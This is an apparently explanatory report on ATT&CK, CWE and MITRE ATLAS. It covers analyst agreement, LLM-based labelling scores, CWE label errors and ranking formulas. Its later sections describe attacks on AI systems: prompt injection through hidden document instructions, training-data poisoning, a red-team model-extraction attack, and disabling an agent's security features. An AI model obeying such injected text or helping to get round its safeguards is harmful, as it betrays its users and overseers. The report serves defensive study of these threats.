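Eight of the top 15 techniques in the earlier study were also in the later top 15. Two lists drawn at random from 201 techniques would have shared about one, so the earlier ranking was informative. But a security team that had prepared only for the earlier 15 would have missed seven of the later 15. Scheduled Task/Job changed the most, falling from first place to outside the top 15.

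This is a poor time-split test because the way techniques were recorded changed along with the attacks. The later study included nearly twice as many different techniques, and the data used several versions of ATT&CK. The Center's *Lessons Learned* reports that some data contained technique numbers MITRE had replaced in 2020, which the staff had to convert with their own scripts. Some techniques may have dropped out because attackers abandoned them, and others because of a new contributor or a new label. The overlap of eight can still serve as a baseline for expert predictions.

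### Why frequency is not harm

In the later study, Modify Registry ranked fourth and Data Encrypted for Impact, the step in which ransomware locks a victim's files, ranked eleventh. Yet encryption can close a hospital, while changing a registry setting usually does little damage by itself. An intruder may also run hundreds of commands before encrypting anything.

The counts also leave out the size of the victim's loss. The 2024 attack on the US company Change Healthcare cost $2.4 billion and affected 192.7 million people, according to *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026). That attack might carry no more weight in a count of sightings than one that an antivirus program stopped on a single laptop. To rank techniques by harm, the Center would need to link sightings to losses, but the data fields it describes cover things like sector, region and software.

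### How far human analysts agree

A sighting's label also depends on who wrote the detection rule. The Center gives the example of an attacker who runs a program through PowerShell from a stolen account. One analyst may label this PowerShell and another Valid Accounts, and both are right.

The best recent agreement between analysts followed a good deal of preparation. In *CTI2TTP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited three people who had passed a labelling test, gave them a 20-page guide and had them practise on five reports. Two of the three then independently labelled every sentence in 150 threat reports. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.76.

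Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. They measured agreement on samples of 195 sentences and then, after relabelling the sentences with low agreement, 98. Average kappa reached 0.68 over 114 techniques, but it stayed below their target of 0.7 for 49 of them. These figures are rough, because 27 of the techniques occur only once in the dataset and most samples would not contain them.

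Both teams ignored sub-techniques, which are harder to tell apart. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) includes them, in 147 labels from 25 reports. Two researchers rated each label on a three-point scale from unsupported to supported. Their kappa, which gave partial credit for near misses, was 0.67. But they were judging existing labels, and two people who both accept a proposed sub-technique might have chosen different ones from the full list of more than 400.

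Agreement scores can also leave out passages that only one person labelled. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), two annotators read a report on a phishing campaign attributed to the Russian group APT29. One made 22 annotations and the other made 19. Eleven annotations were common to both, and the labels matched in eight of those. The published agreement is 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Eight out of eleven is 73%, so the score appears to cover only the common annotations. If the 19 annotations that only one person made count as disagreements, the two annotators matched on 8 of 30, or 27%.

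Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of sentence on which their annotators disagreed. Some sentences described two actions, such as stealing a password and then moving to another computer, and the annotators differed on which was the main one. Others gave only the effect of a technique, so the reader had to infer what the attacker did. In the third kind, the tactic was clear but the technique wasn't. For example, if a report mentions only that the attacker took data out of the network, one person will label the most likely method and another will leave the sentence blank.

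### How well language models label reports

Researchers usually score automated labelling with F1, which is high only if a program has both high precision (the share of its labels that are right) and high recall (the share of the right labels that it finds). Ryan and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on single sentences, and the best had an F1 of 22%. A Llama model reached 32% when they gave it the five most relevant ATT&CK definitions with each sentence.

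Reported scores for earlier tools were as high as 97%. Ryan and colleagues point out that such tools were trained on MITRE's own descriptions, tested on only the 50 most common techniques and scored on whole reports. They also cite a 2025 review by Marvin Büchel and colleagues, whose best results on two existing datasets were 71% and 63%.

Cheng and colleagues got much higher scores with a four-step program. A language model first breaks the report into single actions, and ordinary software finds the sentences that support each one. The model then proposes five techniques per action and checks each technique against MITRE's definition. Without that check, precision fell from 82% to 56%. The table compares the program with a single prompt that asks the same model to reason step by step.

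| Model | F1, single prompt | F1, four steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 62.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 57.9% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 58.0% |

Surprisingly, GPT-4o leads by 16 points despite being the oldest of these models. The prompts and settings may suit it better. Gemini's score rose to 70.9% when the researchers made the final check stricter for it. Newer models have since overtaken all the models in both tests, so the scores probably understate what a current system could do.

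Much of the gap between 32% and 87% comes from differences in scoring. Ryan and colleagues scored each sentence, while Cheng and colleagues scored the list of techniques for the whole report. If a report mentions PowerShell in ten sentences, a program scored on the whole report needs to detect it only once.

Language models often mistake a technique for a neighbouring one. Ryan and colleagues cite a finding that a third of language models' wrong labels belonged to the same tactic as the right one. In their own test, given text about an attacker who "staged a ransomware binary" on several computers, one model chose Data Staged, which covers collecting data before stealing it. The right label was Ingress Tool Transfer, which covers bringing in a tool. Another model chose Hijack Execution Flow for a sentence that contained the words "evade" and "execution" but described no technique.

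### What a score against disputed labels can mean

Suppose two experts each assign 100 labels to the same reports and 80 are identical. A program that reproduced the second expert's labels exactly would have an F1 of 80% against the first expert's, the same as a program that made 20 plain mistakes. So below the level of human agreement, a score does not distinguish errors from defensible readings, and someone has to examine the disputed cases to tell them apart.

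When Cheng and colleagues scored their annotators against one another, the F1 was 81.2%. The program's higher score of 87.4% doesn't show that it beats people, because the human figure is for single sentences and averages over techniques, while the program's is for whole reports and averages over reports.

Even when both are measured on the same scale, a program could exceed human agreement by learning the rule that settles disputes. In this study, a third annotator resolved each disagreement by citing MITRE's definition of the technique, and the program's last step checks against the same definitions. The rule is sensible, but another team might let analysts infer more from context, and the program would do worse on that team's labels.

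Some reference labels are also wrong. Cheng and colleagues reviewed 21 of the 150 reports in TRAM, a widely used dataset from the Center, and found labels on sentences that described no attack, as well as techniques that nobody had labelled. A single expert assigned all the ATT&CK labels in *AnnoCTR* (2024), the dataset behind the 63% in the 2025 review, so that score partly measures how closely a program matches one person's judgment. In *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model drafted the reference labels from attack logs, and GPT-4o and human experts checked them. If the experts missed a plausible mistake, a similar model would be marked correct for repeating it.

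At 82% precision, nearly one label in five is wrong, and an analyst cannot tell from the average which ones. *TRACE-CTI* (2026) tries to address this problem. Cheng and colleagues' program at least links each label to the sentences behind it, so a person can check it.

### Which uses of ATT&CK the evidence supports

The evidence best supports ATT&CK as a shared vocabulary. Trained analysts mostly choose the same technique when they label the same sentence, with kappa values of 0.68 and 0.76, far above chance. The evidence is thinner for sub-techniques and for people without common training. Anyone exchanging labels should include the ATT&CK version and the sentence or log entry behind each label. For example, Ryan and colleagues used version 17.1, and 2.9% of their labels are Impair Defenses, a technique MITRE has since retired.

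For setting priorities, the evidence supports a short common core. The incident reports that Ryan and colleagues labelled come from investigators, not from the Center's contributors, yet eight of their ten commonest techniques are in the Center's later top 15. The order differs considerably:

| Technique | Center's rank, 2021–23 | Rank in Ryan and colleagues, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Command and Scripting Interpreter | 1 | 1 |
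| Obfuscated Files or Information | 2 | 7 |
| Ingress Tool Transfer | 3 | 3 |
| Modify Registry | 4 | Below 10 |
| OS Credential Dumping | 9 | 5 |
| Remote Services | 10 | 2 |
| Data Encrypted for Impact | 11 | 4 |

A security team could reasonably start with techniques that rank high in both lists, then adjust for the systems it runs and the losses it fears most. It shouldn't treat small differences in rank as meaningful or assume that unlisted techniques are rare. Having a detection rule for a technique doesn't guarantee good coverage. In a case study of 144 detection rules, summarised in the Center's *Blog Posts*, the ATT&CK labels alone did not show how deep or how good the coverage was.

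Comparisons between attackers have the weakest support. Rahi and colleagues extracted the techniques that ATT&CK lists for 44 groups, malware families and campaigns that have targeted healthcare. They treat the totals, such as 82 techniques for the Chinese group APT41 and 64 for the criminal group Wizard Spider, as a measure of technical depth. But groups that analysts have written about more often tend to have more techniques listed, whatever their skill.

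They also report that Initial Access, the tactic of getting into a network, fell from 9.0% of technique use in 2017 to zero in 2024, although attackers were plainly still getting into hospitals. The researchers dated each technique by when MITRE created the entry for the earliest attacker linked to it. If they counted each technique only in that year, as their description suggests, a technique that attackers used every year would be missing from the later figures. They acknowledge that the fall could also reflect fewer reports of such techniques.

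Labelling differences add to the problem, since the two people who read the APT29 report would have given the same attacker noticeably different profiles. An analyst would need the same people to label both groups, from similar amounts of reporting and with the same version of ATT&CK, before concluding that the groups behave differently.

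## CWE: sorting software flaws by root cause and ranking the most dangerous

CWE catalogues the mistakes that let attackers do what ATT&CK describes. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

CWE weaknesses have four levels, from broadest to most specific: pillar, class, base and variant. Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020), in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, explain that the levels differ in how many of five things an entry specifies: behaviour, property, technology, programming language and resource. A class specifies one or two, a base weakness two or three, and a variant at least three. The pillar Improper Access Control (CWE-284), for example, covers almost any case in which someone gets access they should not have. Code injection (CWE-94) is a base weakness in which a program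 lets outside text become part of its own code. Its variant, eval injection (CWE-95), also specifies the kind of command involved, one that runs text as code.

A pillar is a poor label because a developer can't tell from it what to fix. In its *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), MITRE recommends labelling vulnerabilities with base weaknesses and variants. MITRE marks every entry as Allowed, Allowed-with-Review, Discouraged or Prohibited for this purpose. The label should also name the flaw's root cause, regardless of what an attacker gains from it.

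### How a weakness enters the list

Outsiders can submit content through an online repository, and working groups draft some entries. One such group wrote CWE-1461, a chip-design entry new in version 5.0. Engineers describe a chip in code, test the description in a simulator and then use software to turn it into circuits. CWE-1461 covers cases where the circuits behave differently from the simulation in a way that affects security. The group's 26 members came from companies such as Intel and Siemens, and from universities, NIST (the US standards agency) and MITRE. They debated the entry's scope and its relation to existing entries, and revised the text repeatedly. AI tools drafted parts of the text, which the experts then edited.

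MITRE describes the starting point for a new CWE entry as a gap in coverage, whereas a new ATT&CK technique needs a real attack. MITRE's *2025 CWE MIHW Methodology* (2025) explains how another hardware group chose the most important hardware weaknesses, and it includes a simple way to record such gaps. The group examined 4,112 items from vulnerability records, company advisories and research papers, and labelled a flaw "Gap" if it was clearly in the hardware but no CWE entry fitted. Counting those labels gives only a lower limit on what CWE is missing, because just 478 of the items were hardware flaws described in enough detail to classify. The group supplemented this limited evidence with two polls of experts, each with fewer than 20 usable responses.

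### Who labels a vulnerability

A vulnerability gets its CVE number from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), usually the company that makes the product, but sometimes a research firm, an open-source project or a bug-bounty platform. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) counts 458 CNAs in 40 countries as of mid-2025. The CNA writes the description and may add a CWE label and a severity score. MITRE found a CNA's label on 67% of the records behind its 2025 ranking, up from 53% a year earlier. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can add a label after publication.

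For years most records also got a second label and severity score from analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), who aimed to examine every record. A backlog began to build up in early 2024. In 2025 the analysts processed nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, but annual submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. On 15 April 2026 NIST therefore stopped trying to analyse every record (NIST, 2026). ThaiCERT's *NIST Adjusts Vulnerability Database Policy to Focus on High-Risk Threats* lists the three groups that still have priority: vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, those in software that the US federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical.

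NIST moved the old backlog to a category called "Not Scheduled". It no longer routinely adds a severity score when the CNA has supplied one, and it re-examines an edited record only if it knows that the edit matters. Users can ask for exceptions by email. A vulnerability outside the priority groups may now have only the CNA's label, or no label if the CNA leaves the field blank.

### How often the labels are right

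Competent organisations often label the same flaw differently. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) compares the NVD with the database of the software company Red Hat and reports different labels for 44.3% of the vulnerabilities that both had labelled. Some of these labels differ only in their level of detail. For CVE-2023-38545, the NVD chose Out-of-bounds Write (CWE-787), in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it, and Red Hat chose CWE-119, a broader class of memory errors.

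A disagreement rate doesn't show who is right. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) went back to the evidence for 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Their program used language models to read each vulnerability's description, code and patch and choose the best CWE entry under MITRE's definitions. They did not train it on NVD labels, because it would have learned the NVD's labeling patterns. When its choice differed from the NVD's, a second model judged the disagreement.

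| Verdict on the NVD's label | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Same as the program's label | 49.7% |
| Overlaps with the program's label | 25.0% |
| Different but defensible | 6.4% |
| NVD right, program wrong | 15.3% |
| Contradicted by the evidence | 3.6% |

Only half the labels match exactly, but as many as 65% could be exactly right, because the program was wrong in another 15.3% of cases. Two of the researchers checked all 564 labels in the last row by hand and confirmed 434 as errors, which is 2.8% of the sample. The true error rate is probably a little higher, because the second model caught only 84% of the known errors in a test. The sample leaves out proprietary software, whose code and patches outsiders can't read.

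The most common error, at 23% of those confirmed, was to label a flaw's consequence instead of its cause. In one case, encryption software could reuse a number that must never occur twice with the same key, which allowed attackers to work out a secret key and forge messages. The record was labelled as exposure of sensitive information, so a developer searching for this encryption mistake by its own CWE number would not find it. Another record, for a program that read past the end of a piece of memory, had the right label when it was published. Three days later an NVD analyst added "memory leak". In CWE, that term means that a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, whereas this flaw leaked the contents of memory.

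Over 16% of the labels were entries that MITRE discourages or prohibits. These labels were rarely wrong, but readers still have to find the actual mistake themselves.

Accuracy also varied by CNA. The NVD label matched the program's for 84% of records from Wordfence, a WordPress security company, but for 39% of Red Hat's. Nong and colleagues call the CNA the strongest sign of a label's quality, but part of this gap may come from the kinds of flaws each CNA handles. WordPress add-ons often have cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker plant a script in a web page that other people view, and labels for that weakness matched 89% of the time across the whole sample. Memory errors are harder to classify. The researchers explain differences between programming languages this way, and the same explanation could apply to CNAs.

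They also report that contradicted labels have become more common, rising from 1–3% in 2017–2018 to 3–6% since 2021, but the rate was highest in 2019, at 6.1%, and has shown no clear trend since. The NVD's cutback in analysis could still make errors last longer. One record from 2026 describes a program that runs text from a log file as Python code. The record is labeled as a flaw that lets attackers inject commands into a database query, although the program makes no such query. The NVD has marked the record as not scheduled for analysis, and the label has stayed.

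### The Top 25 formula

MITRE publishes an annual Top 25 of the most dangerous software weaknesses, which inherits whatever errors the labels contain. It was once a matter of opinion. For the *2010 CWE/SANS Top 25* (2010), participants voted on 41 nominees. Since 2019 MITRE has calculated the ranking from vulnerability records. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula, which in words is:

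frequency = (records with this label − fewest for any weakness) / (most for any weakness − fewest for any weakness)

severity = (mean severity score for this weakness − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

danger score = frequency × severity × 100

The severity scores come from CVSS, a standard that rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it can do. The ranking uses only scores from versions 3.0 and 3.1.

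Suppose the number of records per weakness runs from 1 to 5,001 and the severity scores run from 2 to 10. A rare but severe weakness has 101 records with a mean severity of 9.6. Its frequency is 100 / 5,000 = 0.02 and its severity is 7.6 / 8 = 0.95, so its danger score is 0.02 × 0.95 × 100 = 1.9. A common, moderate weakness has 2,501 records with a mean severity of 6. Its frequency and severity are both 0.5, so its score is 25. Even if every record of the rare weakness had the maximum severity of 10, its score would only rise to 2. The rare weakness would need about 1,300 records to reach 25 at its present severity.

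Galhardo and colleagues, some of whom worked at NIST, applied the formula to 17,308 vulnerabilities from 2019 and found that it produced almost the same ranking as frequency alone. The two lists never differed by more than three entries at any length, and their top 20s were identical. Only one of the ten most severe weaknesses made the top 20. This happens because a few weaknesses have thousands of records and most have very few, while the mean severities are much closer together.

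They also found a smaller mistake. The formula compares a weakness's mean severity with the highest and lowest scores of individual vulnerabilities. Means are less extreme than individual scores, so the severity term ran from 0.28 to 0.97 instead of from 0 to 1, which weakened its influence further.

Galhardo and colleagues' alternative uses the highest and lowest mean severities, and takes the logarithm of the frequency twice to shrink the gaps between common and rare weaknesses. If the mean severities in the example run from 4 to 10, the rare weakness now scores 67 and the common one 32, reversing their order. This may go too far in the other direction, since a weakness with 25 times as many records gets a frequency term only about a third larger. They chose the double logarithm because it spread the frequencies more evenly, a statistical reason that doesn't establish how much frequency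 ought to matter.

MITRE appears to have adopted neither change. The 2025 formula still multiplies frequency by severity, with severity scaled to the highest and lowest scores in the data. MITRE defends the role of frequency by arguing that a mistake developers rarely make does not belong on the list. MITRE (2019) wrote that "rarely exploited" weaknesses would not score highly, but the formula has never counted exploitation. On the 2025 page, MITRE uses the more accurate phrase "rarely discovered".

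The dominance of frequency does protect the ranking from unreliable severity scores. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores that CNAs and the NVD gave to the same vulnerabilities. For 194 of 266 CNAs, the median record differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight questions that determine the score. Microsoft rated one vulnerability "Critical" and another with an identical description "Medium". Such differences would matter more under the alternative formula.

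### Relabelling the 2025 data

The 2025 ranking draws on 39,080 records published between 1 June 2024 and 1 June 2025. MITRE's software flagged 9,468 of them (24%) because the label was too broad or often misused, or because words in the description suggested a different weakness. A language-model tool that Chris Madden of Yahoo developed then suggested more specific labels. The flagged records came from 281 CNAs, and on 19 August 2025 MITRE emailed each CNA its own records to confirm or correct.

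Replies from 170 CNAs covered only 2,459 records. MITRE dealt with two other large groups itself. One CNA, with 1,884 flagged records, had often given both a specific label and its broader parent, so MITRE removed the parents to stop the same flaw counting towards two entries. MITRE also reviewed 738 of the 1,266 flagged records from its own service, which handles vulnerabilities that no other CNA will. Up to about 4,400 of the flagged records, or 46%, may therefore have kept a doubtful label.

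The software is also unlikely to catch mistakes that past analysts made consistently, because MITRE compiled its keywords from earlier years' analysis. MITRE calls the language model's suggestions a good starting point and says reviewers did not always accept them, but it reports no accuracy figure.

### Four new entries from a change of method

SecurityWeek (2025) counted six new entries in the 2025 Top 25. Four had never been ranked before, and they made the list largely because MITRE changed how it counts.

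The NVD normally chooses its labels from a simplified set of about 130 weaknesses called View-1003. Until 2025, MITRE converted all labels to this set before calculating the ranking. It replaced a label outside the set with its nearest ancestor in the set, or discarded the label if it had none. Heap-based Buffer Overflow, in which a program overfills a particular area of memory, is not in the set, so it counted as Out-of-bounds Write. In 2025, MITRE used the labels without converting them.

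| Weakness | 2024 rank | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds Write | 2 | 5 |
| Classic Buffer Overflow | Not ranked | 11 |
| Stack-based Buffer Overflow | Not ranked | 14 |
| Heap-based Buffer Overflow | Not ranked | 16 |
| Improper Access Control | Not ranked | 19 |
| Improper Privilege Management | 15 | 29 |

The buffer overflow entries joined the Top 25 because the method changed, not because developers had begun to write more of them. The change also pushed some broad entries down. Improper Privilege Management had 219 records in 2025 but would have had 633 under the old method, which MITRE thinks would probably have kept it in the Top 25. The other two newcomers rose from 26th and 30th place. Their rise may be real, but it was easier because broad entries above them had fallen.

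MITRE explains this on its website and gives the four entries no rank for the previous year. SiteGuarding, a website security company, still wrote that they signalled "growing concerns about memory safety and authorization gaps". Anyone who compares only the two published lists could easily make the same mistake.

MITRE's evidence that labelling has improved is affected too. The share of Top 25 labels that are Discouraged fell from 10.2% to 5.4%, which MITRE attributes to a "marked improvement" in labelling. But several Discouraged entries had only moved to the next 15 places, which MITRE covers in *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025). Across the top 40, the share fell less, from 10.7% to 7.5%. MITRE says it also saw a reduction with the old method, so some of the improvement is probably genuine.

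### The ranking against known exploitation

A common weakness may not interest attackers. In January 2026 MITRE applied the same formula to the 182 vulnerabilities from the period that were in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The table takes its ranks from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) and its counts of exploited vulnerabilities from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) and *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026).

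| Weakness | Rank among exploited | Rank in Top 25 | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS Command Injection | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| Use After Free | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds Write | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Missing Authentication for Critical Function | 4 | 21 | 11 |
| Deserialization of Untrusted Data | 5 | 15 | 11 |
| Path Traversal | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Code Injection | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Authentication Bypass Using an Alternate Path | 8 | Below 25 | 6 |
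| Heap-based Buffer Overflow | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Cross-site Scripting | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| SQL Injection | Below 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Cross-Site Request Forgery | Below 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Missing Authorization | Below 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds Read | Below 10 | 8 | 3 |

Nine of the ten exploited weaknesses are in the Top 25, and six are in its first ten, but the order is very different. None of the first four weaknesses in the Top 25 ranks higher than tenth for exploitation, and seven of the 25 have no known exploited vulnerability from the period. Missing Authentication, where a program doesn't check who is using an important function, is 17 places higher on the exploitation list than in the Top 25.

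The most striking absence is cross-site request forgery (CSRF). On CWE's mailing list, Joe (2025) noted that it had been in the Top 25 since 2009 and asked why no exploited vulnerability was attributed to it. MITRE suggests that the count of zero may result from reporting bias. In a CSRF attack, the victim follows a malicious link and their browser sends a valid request to a website they are logged in to, so the website's defenders see an ordinary request from a genuine user.

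It is also unclear why CSRF ranks so high in the Top 25. In Help Net Security's *Inside the 2024 CWE Top 25* (2024), MITRE's Alec Summers suggested that CSRF might have risen because researchers were looking for it more or had better tools, or because attackers were more interested in it, but could not say which. MITRE also mentions that scanning tools find some kinds of flaw easily, which would raise those flaws' counts whether or not anyone exploited them.

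The exploitation ranking is based on few cases. According to MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026), the weakness in 11th place had only four records, and beyond tenth place a single record can change the order. With counts this close, severity also affects the order, and cross-site scripting, with seven exploited vulnerabilities, ranks below two weaknesses with six.

The previous year's lists allow a rough test of how well each predicts later exploitation. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2025) covers 144 exploited vulnerabilities published between June 2023 and June 2024. Seven of its ten weaknesses were again among the ten most exploited the following year, compared with five of the first ten in the general 2024 ranking. Earlier exploitation was therefore a better guide to later exploitation than the Top 25 was, although a difference of two weaknesses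 is small. The old conversion of labels does not explain the difference, because the weakness it kept out of the general ranking, Heap-based Buffer Overflow, was also missing from the earlier exploitation list.

Attackers also seemed to neglect CSRF, Missing Authorization and Out-of-bounds Read, which were in the top ten of the general ranking in both years but on neither year's exploitation list. The biggest change was in OS Command Injection, where an attacker gets a program to pass a command to the operating system. Its exploited vulnerabilities rose from six to 20, while the total grew by only about a quarter.

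A team deciding what to patch first is better off starting with the exploitation list. The Top 25 is more useful to a company choosing what to teach its programmers, because it shows which mistakes people keep making and finding. Future comparisons of the two lists will need more care, because NIST now gives exploited vulnerabilities a second assessment that many others will not get.

### How AI entered CWE

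MITRE set up an AI Working Group to help write entries on AI. With the group's help, MITRE (2024) added CWE's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427 (Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting), in version 4.16 on 19 November 2024. The entry applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that the model can't distinguish the developer's instructions from other people's text.

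People may not use a CWE entry even when it fits a flaw. CWE-1427 was about seven months old when Aim Security published EchoLeak, but EchoLeak has had two labels, and neither was CWE-1427.

In April 2026 MITRE collected the entries most relevant to AI in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, also called view 1448. A view is a selection of entries for a particular audience. This one has 17 weaknesses, of which only four are specific to AI:

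- CWE-1039: a system that recognises things such as images or sounds doesn't properly handle inputs that someone has altered to fool it.
- CWE-1426: a product doesn't adequately check what a generative model produces.
- CWE-1427: prompt injection, as above.
- CWE-1434: the settings of a generative model produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs.

The other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses that often occur in AI products, which are mostly conventional software around a model. They include path traversal, code injection and missing authorization. MITRE says it included them because many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve common weaknesses.

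AI-written code may also affect the rankings. Summers said in 2024 that MITRE could not tell from the records which vulnerabilities came from AI-assisted programming, but that AI tools could make the same mistakes as people. CWE would not need new entries for those mistakes.

### Which AI failures are weaknesses

A CWE entry works best when a flaw comes from a specific choice that a developer could have made differently. Many failures of AI products fit this description. If an assistant only needs to read files but can also delete them, the developer gave it too much access. This is CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges, which MITRE also lists under the name "Excessive Agency". If loading a model file runs an attacker's code, the product unpacked untrusted data unsafely, which is CWE-502.

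An attack that starts with a prompt can still rely on an ordinary coding mistake. Nong and colleagues describe an application that read documents from the internet and displayed its AI model's answers without sanitizing them. Someone could hide instructions in a document that made the model output a script, which the user's browser would then run. Two labels in the vulnerability's record correctly identify it as cross-site scripting, which developers know how to prevent. An NVD analyst added a third label, command injection, which Nong and colleagues consider wrong because no system command is involved. The analyst may have been thinking of the prompt injection, since EchoLeak's first label was also command injection.

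Prompt injection fits CWE less well. A developer can prevent most SQL injection by sending the database its command separately from the user's data. Language models have no equally dependable separation, because instructions and data both reach them as text. A developer can make prompt injection less likely by marking or filtering outside text, but can't rule it out. CWE-1427 places the flaw in how the product builds its prompts, but much of the cause lies in the model, which the developer may have bought from another company.

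MITRE, by contrast, argues in a note on view 1448 that the distinction between control and data matters less for CWE, since an entry describes insecure behaviour whether the cause is design, code, settings or data. That is reasonable for naming and counting flaws, but less helpful to a developer who looks up the entry to learn what to change.

CWE-1434 depends on an "unacceptably high rate" of bad outputs, so no single output can show that the weakness is present. Two analysts would need to agree on a test and an acceptable rate before they could agree on the label. CWE-1426 could become a catch-all because it covers insufficient checks against a product's security, content or privacy policy, and almost any harmful output could count as evidence of insufficient checks.

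Some failures had no entry of their own in the view as of version 4.20. If an attacker adds false examples to a model's training data, the poisoning is an attack, and the weakness behind it might be a failure to check where the data came from. A model that has learned to pursue the wrong goal is even harder to classify, because there may be no attacker and no single faulty decision. MITRE acknowledges that it is "still difficult" to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them, and that much of the research has focused on attacks.

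### What version 5.0 changed

Version 5.0 mainly changed how entries record information. Each entry can now list its dimensions, which are the aspects of a weakness it covers, such as a behaviour or a resource. A link between two entries can list the dimensions on which they differ. An analyst choosing between a parent entry and its child could then see that the child only adds, for example, a particular kind of memory. Analysts who read the entries might therefore choose overly general labels less often.

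Entries can also have a new relationship, "Overlaps", for weaknesses whose scopes are partly the same. MITRE calls such cases uncommon, although Nong and colleagues put a quarter of the NVD's labels in their overlap group. Many of those may be parent-child pairs, which CWE already linked. If MITRE records overlaps thoroughly, anyone measuring agreement between analysts could separate harmless differences from errors without using a language model.

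A CWE entry can now include the phase of an AI system's development in which a weakness arises, and where developers can detect or prevent it. The earlier format offered only the phases of conventional software projects. MITRE is also merging its specialist groups into a Cross-Domain Special Interest Group, which will cover software, hardware and AI.

The new format can break programs that read CWE automatically. For instance, it renames "Category" to "Grouping" because people confused categories with classes. MITRE released version 4.21 on the same day with parallel content in the old format, but some of the new information appears there only as notes.

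## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of attacks on AI built from research as well as incidents

CWE has no obvious place for the poisoning of training data, because its entries describe mistakes, not attacks. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists "Poison Training Data" as a technique. ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, but MITRE accepts weaker evidence for it, so a technique can enter ATLAS before anyone has used it in a real attack.

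### Why attacks on AI have their own catalogue

In 2020 Microsoft's red team attacked a company model that automatically allocated cloud computing resources. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy of it. They looked for inputs that the copy handled wrongly, then used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. ATT&CK covers breaking into the computer that runs a model, but this team only needed to send queries to the model.

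At the time, reports of such attacks were scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, and authors used different terms for the same thing. That October, MITRE, Microsoft and others started a shared list called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which they relaunched as ATLAS in 2021. Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS Assess* describes the original aim as putting attacks on machine learning into a framework like ATT&CK, which security analysts already knew.

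Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS come from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how much of the model an attacker can reach, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing the attack. In the Microsoft exercise, the team's ability to send queries falls under AI Model Access, and the copy they trained falls under AI Attack Staging. Staging is hard to prevent because attackers can do much of it on their own computers, where the victim can't see it.

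Each shared tactic links to its ATT&CK counterpart, so an analyst can follow an intrusion from an office network to a model. One link has become misleading. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, still has a tactic called Defense Evasion and links it to TA0005, which has been called Stealth in ATT&CK since April 2026. ATLAS's Defense Evasion includes changing an AI agent's settings to switch off its security features, which would now fit better under Defense Impairment in ATT&CK.

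### What each maturity grade requires

According to Rubinlake's summary of the inclusion rule, MITRE builds ATLAS from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. ATT&CK excludes techniques known only from such demonstrations.

The looser rule makes sense for a new technology, especially since many attacks on models resemble ordinary use. Someone copying a company's model through queries may look like a customer who asks a lot of questions.

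The drawback is that ATLAS mixes things attackers have done with things researchers have shown they could do. Even people who teach the catalogue can blur the two. CyberDefenders describes the case studies in ATLAS as "real attacks on real systems", although its own opening example is Microsoft testing its own model. Another of its examples did involve hostile outsiders, who in 2016 fed coordinated abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft withdrew Tay within about a day.

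In September 2025 MITRE added a "maturity" grade to each technique in the data file to show how strong the evidence is:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident against such a system.

Only Realized techniques would clearly meet ATT&CK's present rule. EchoLeak, which has no known victim, would count as evidence for the Demonstrated grade. The line between the first two grades depends on what counts as "realistic". If a researcher attacked a small open-weight model connected to a test mailbox on a laptop, one analyst might call that a laboratory result and another a realistic demonstration.

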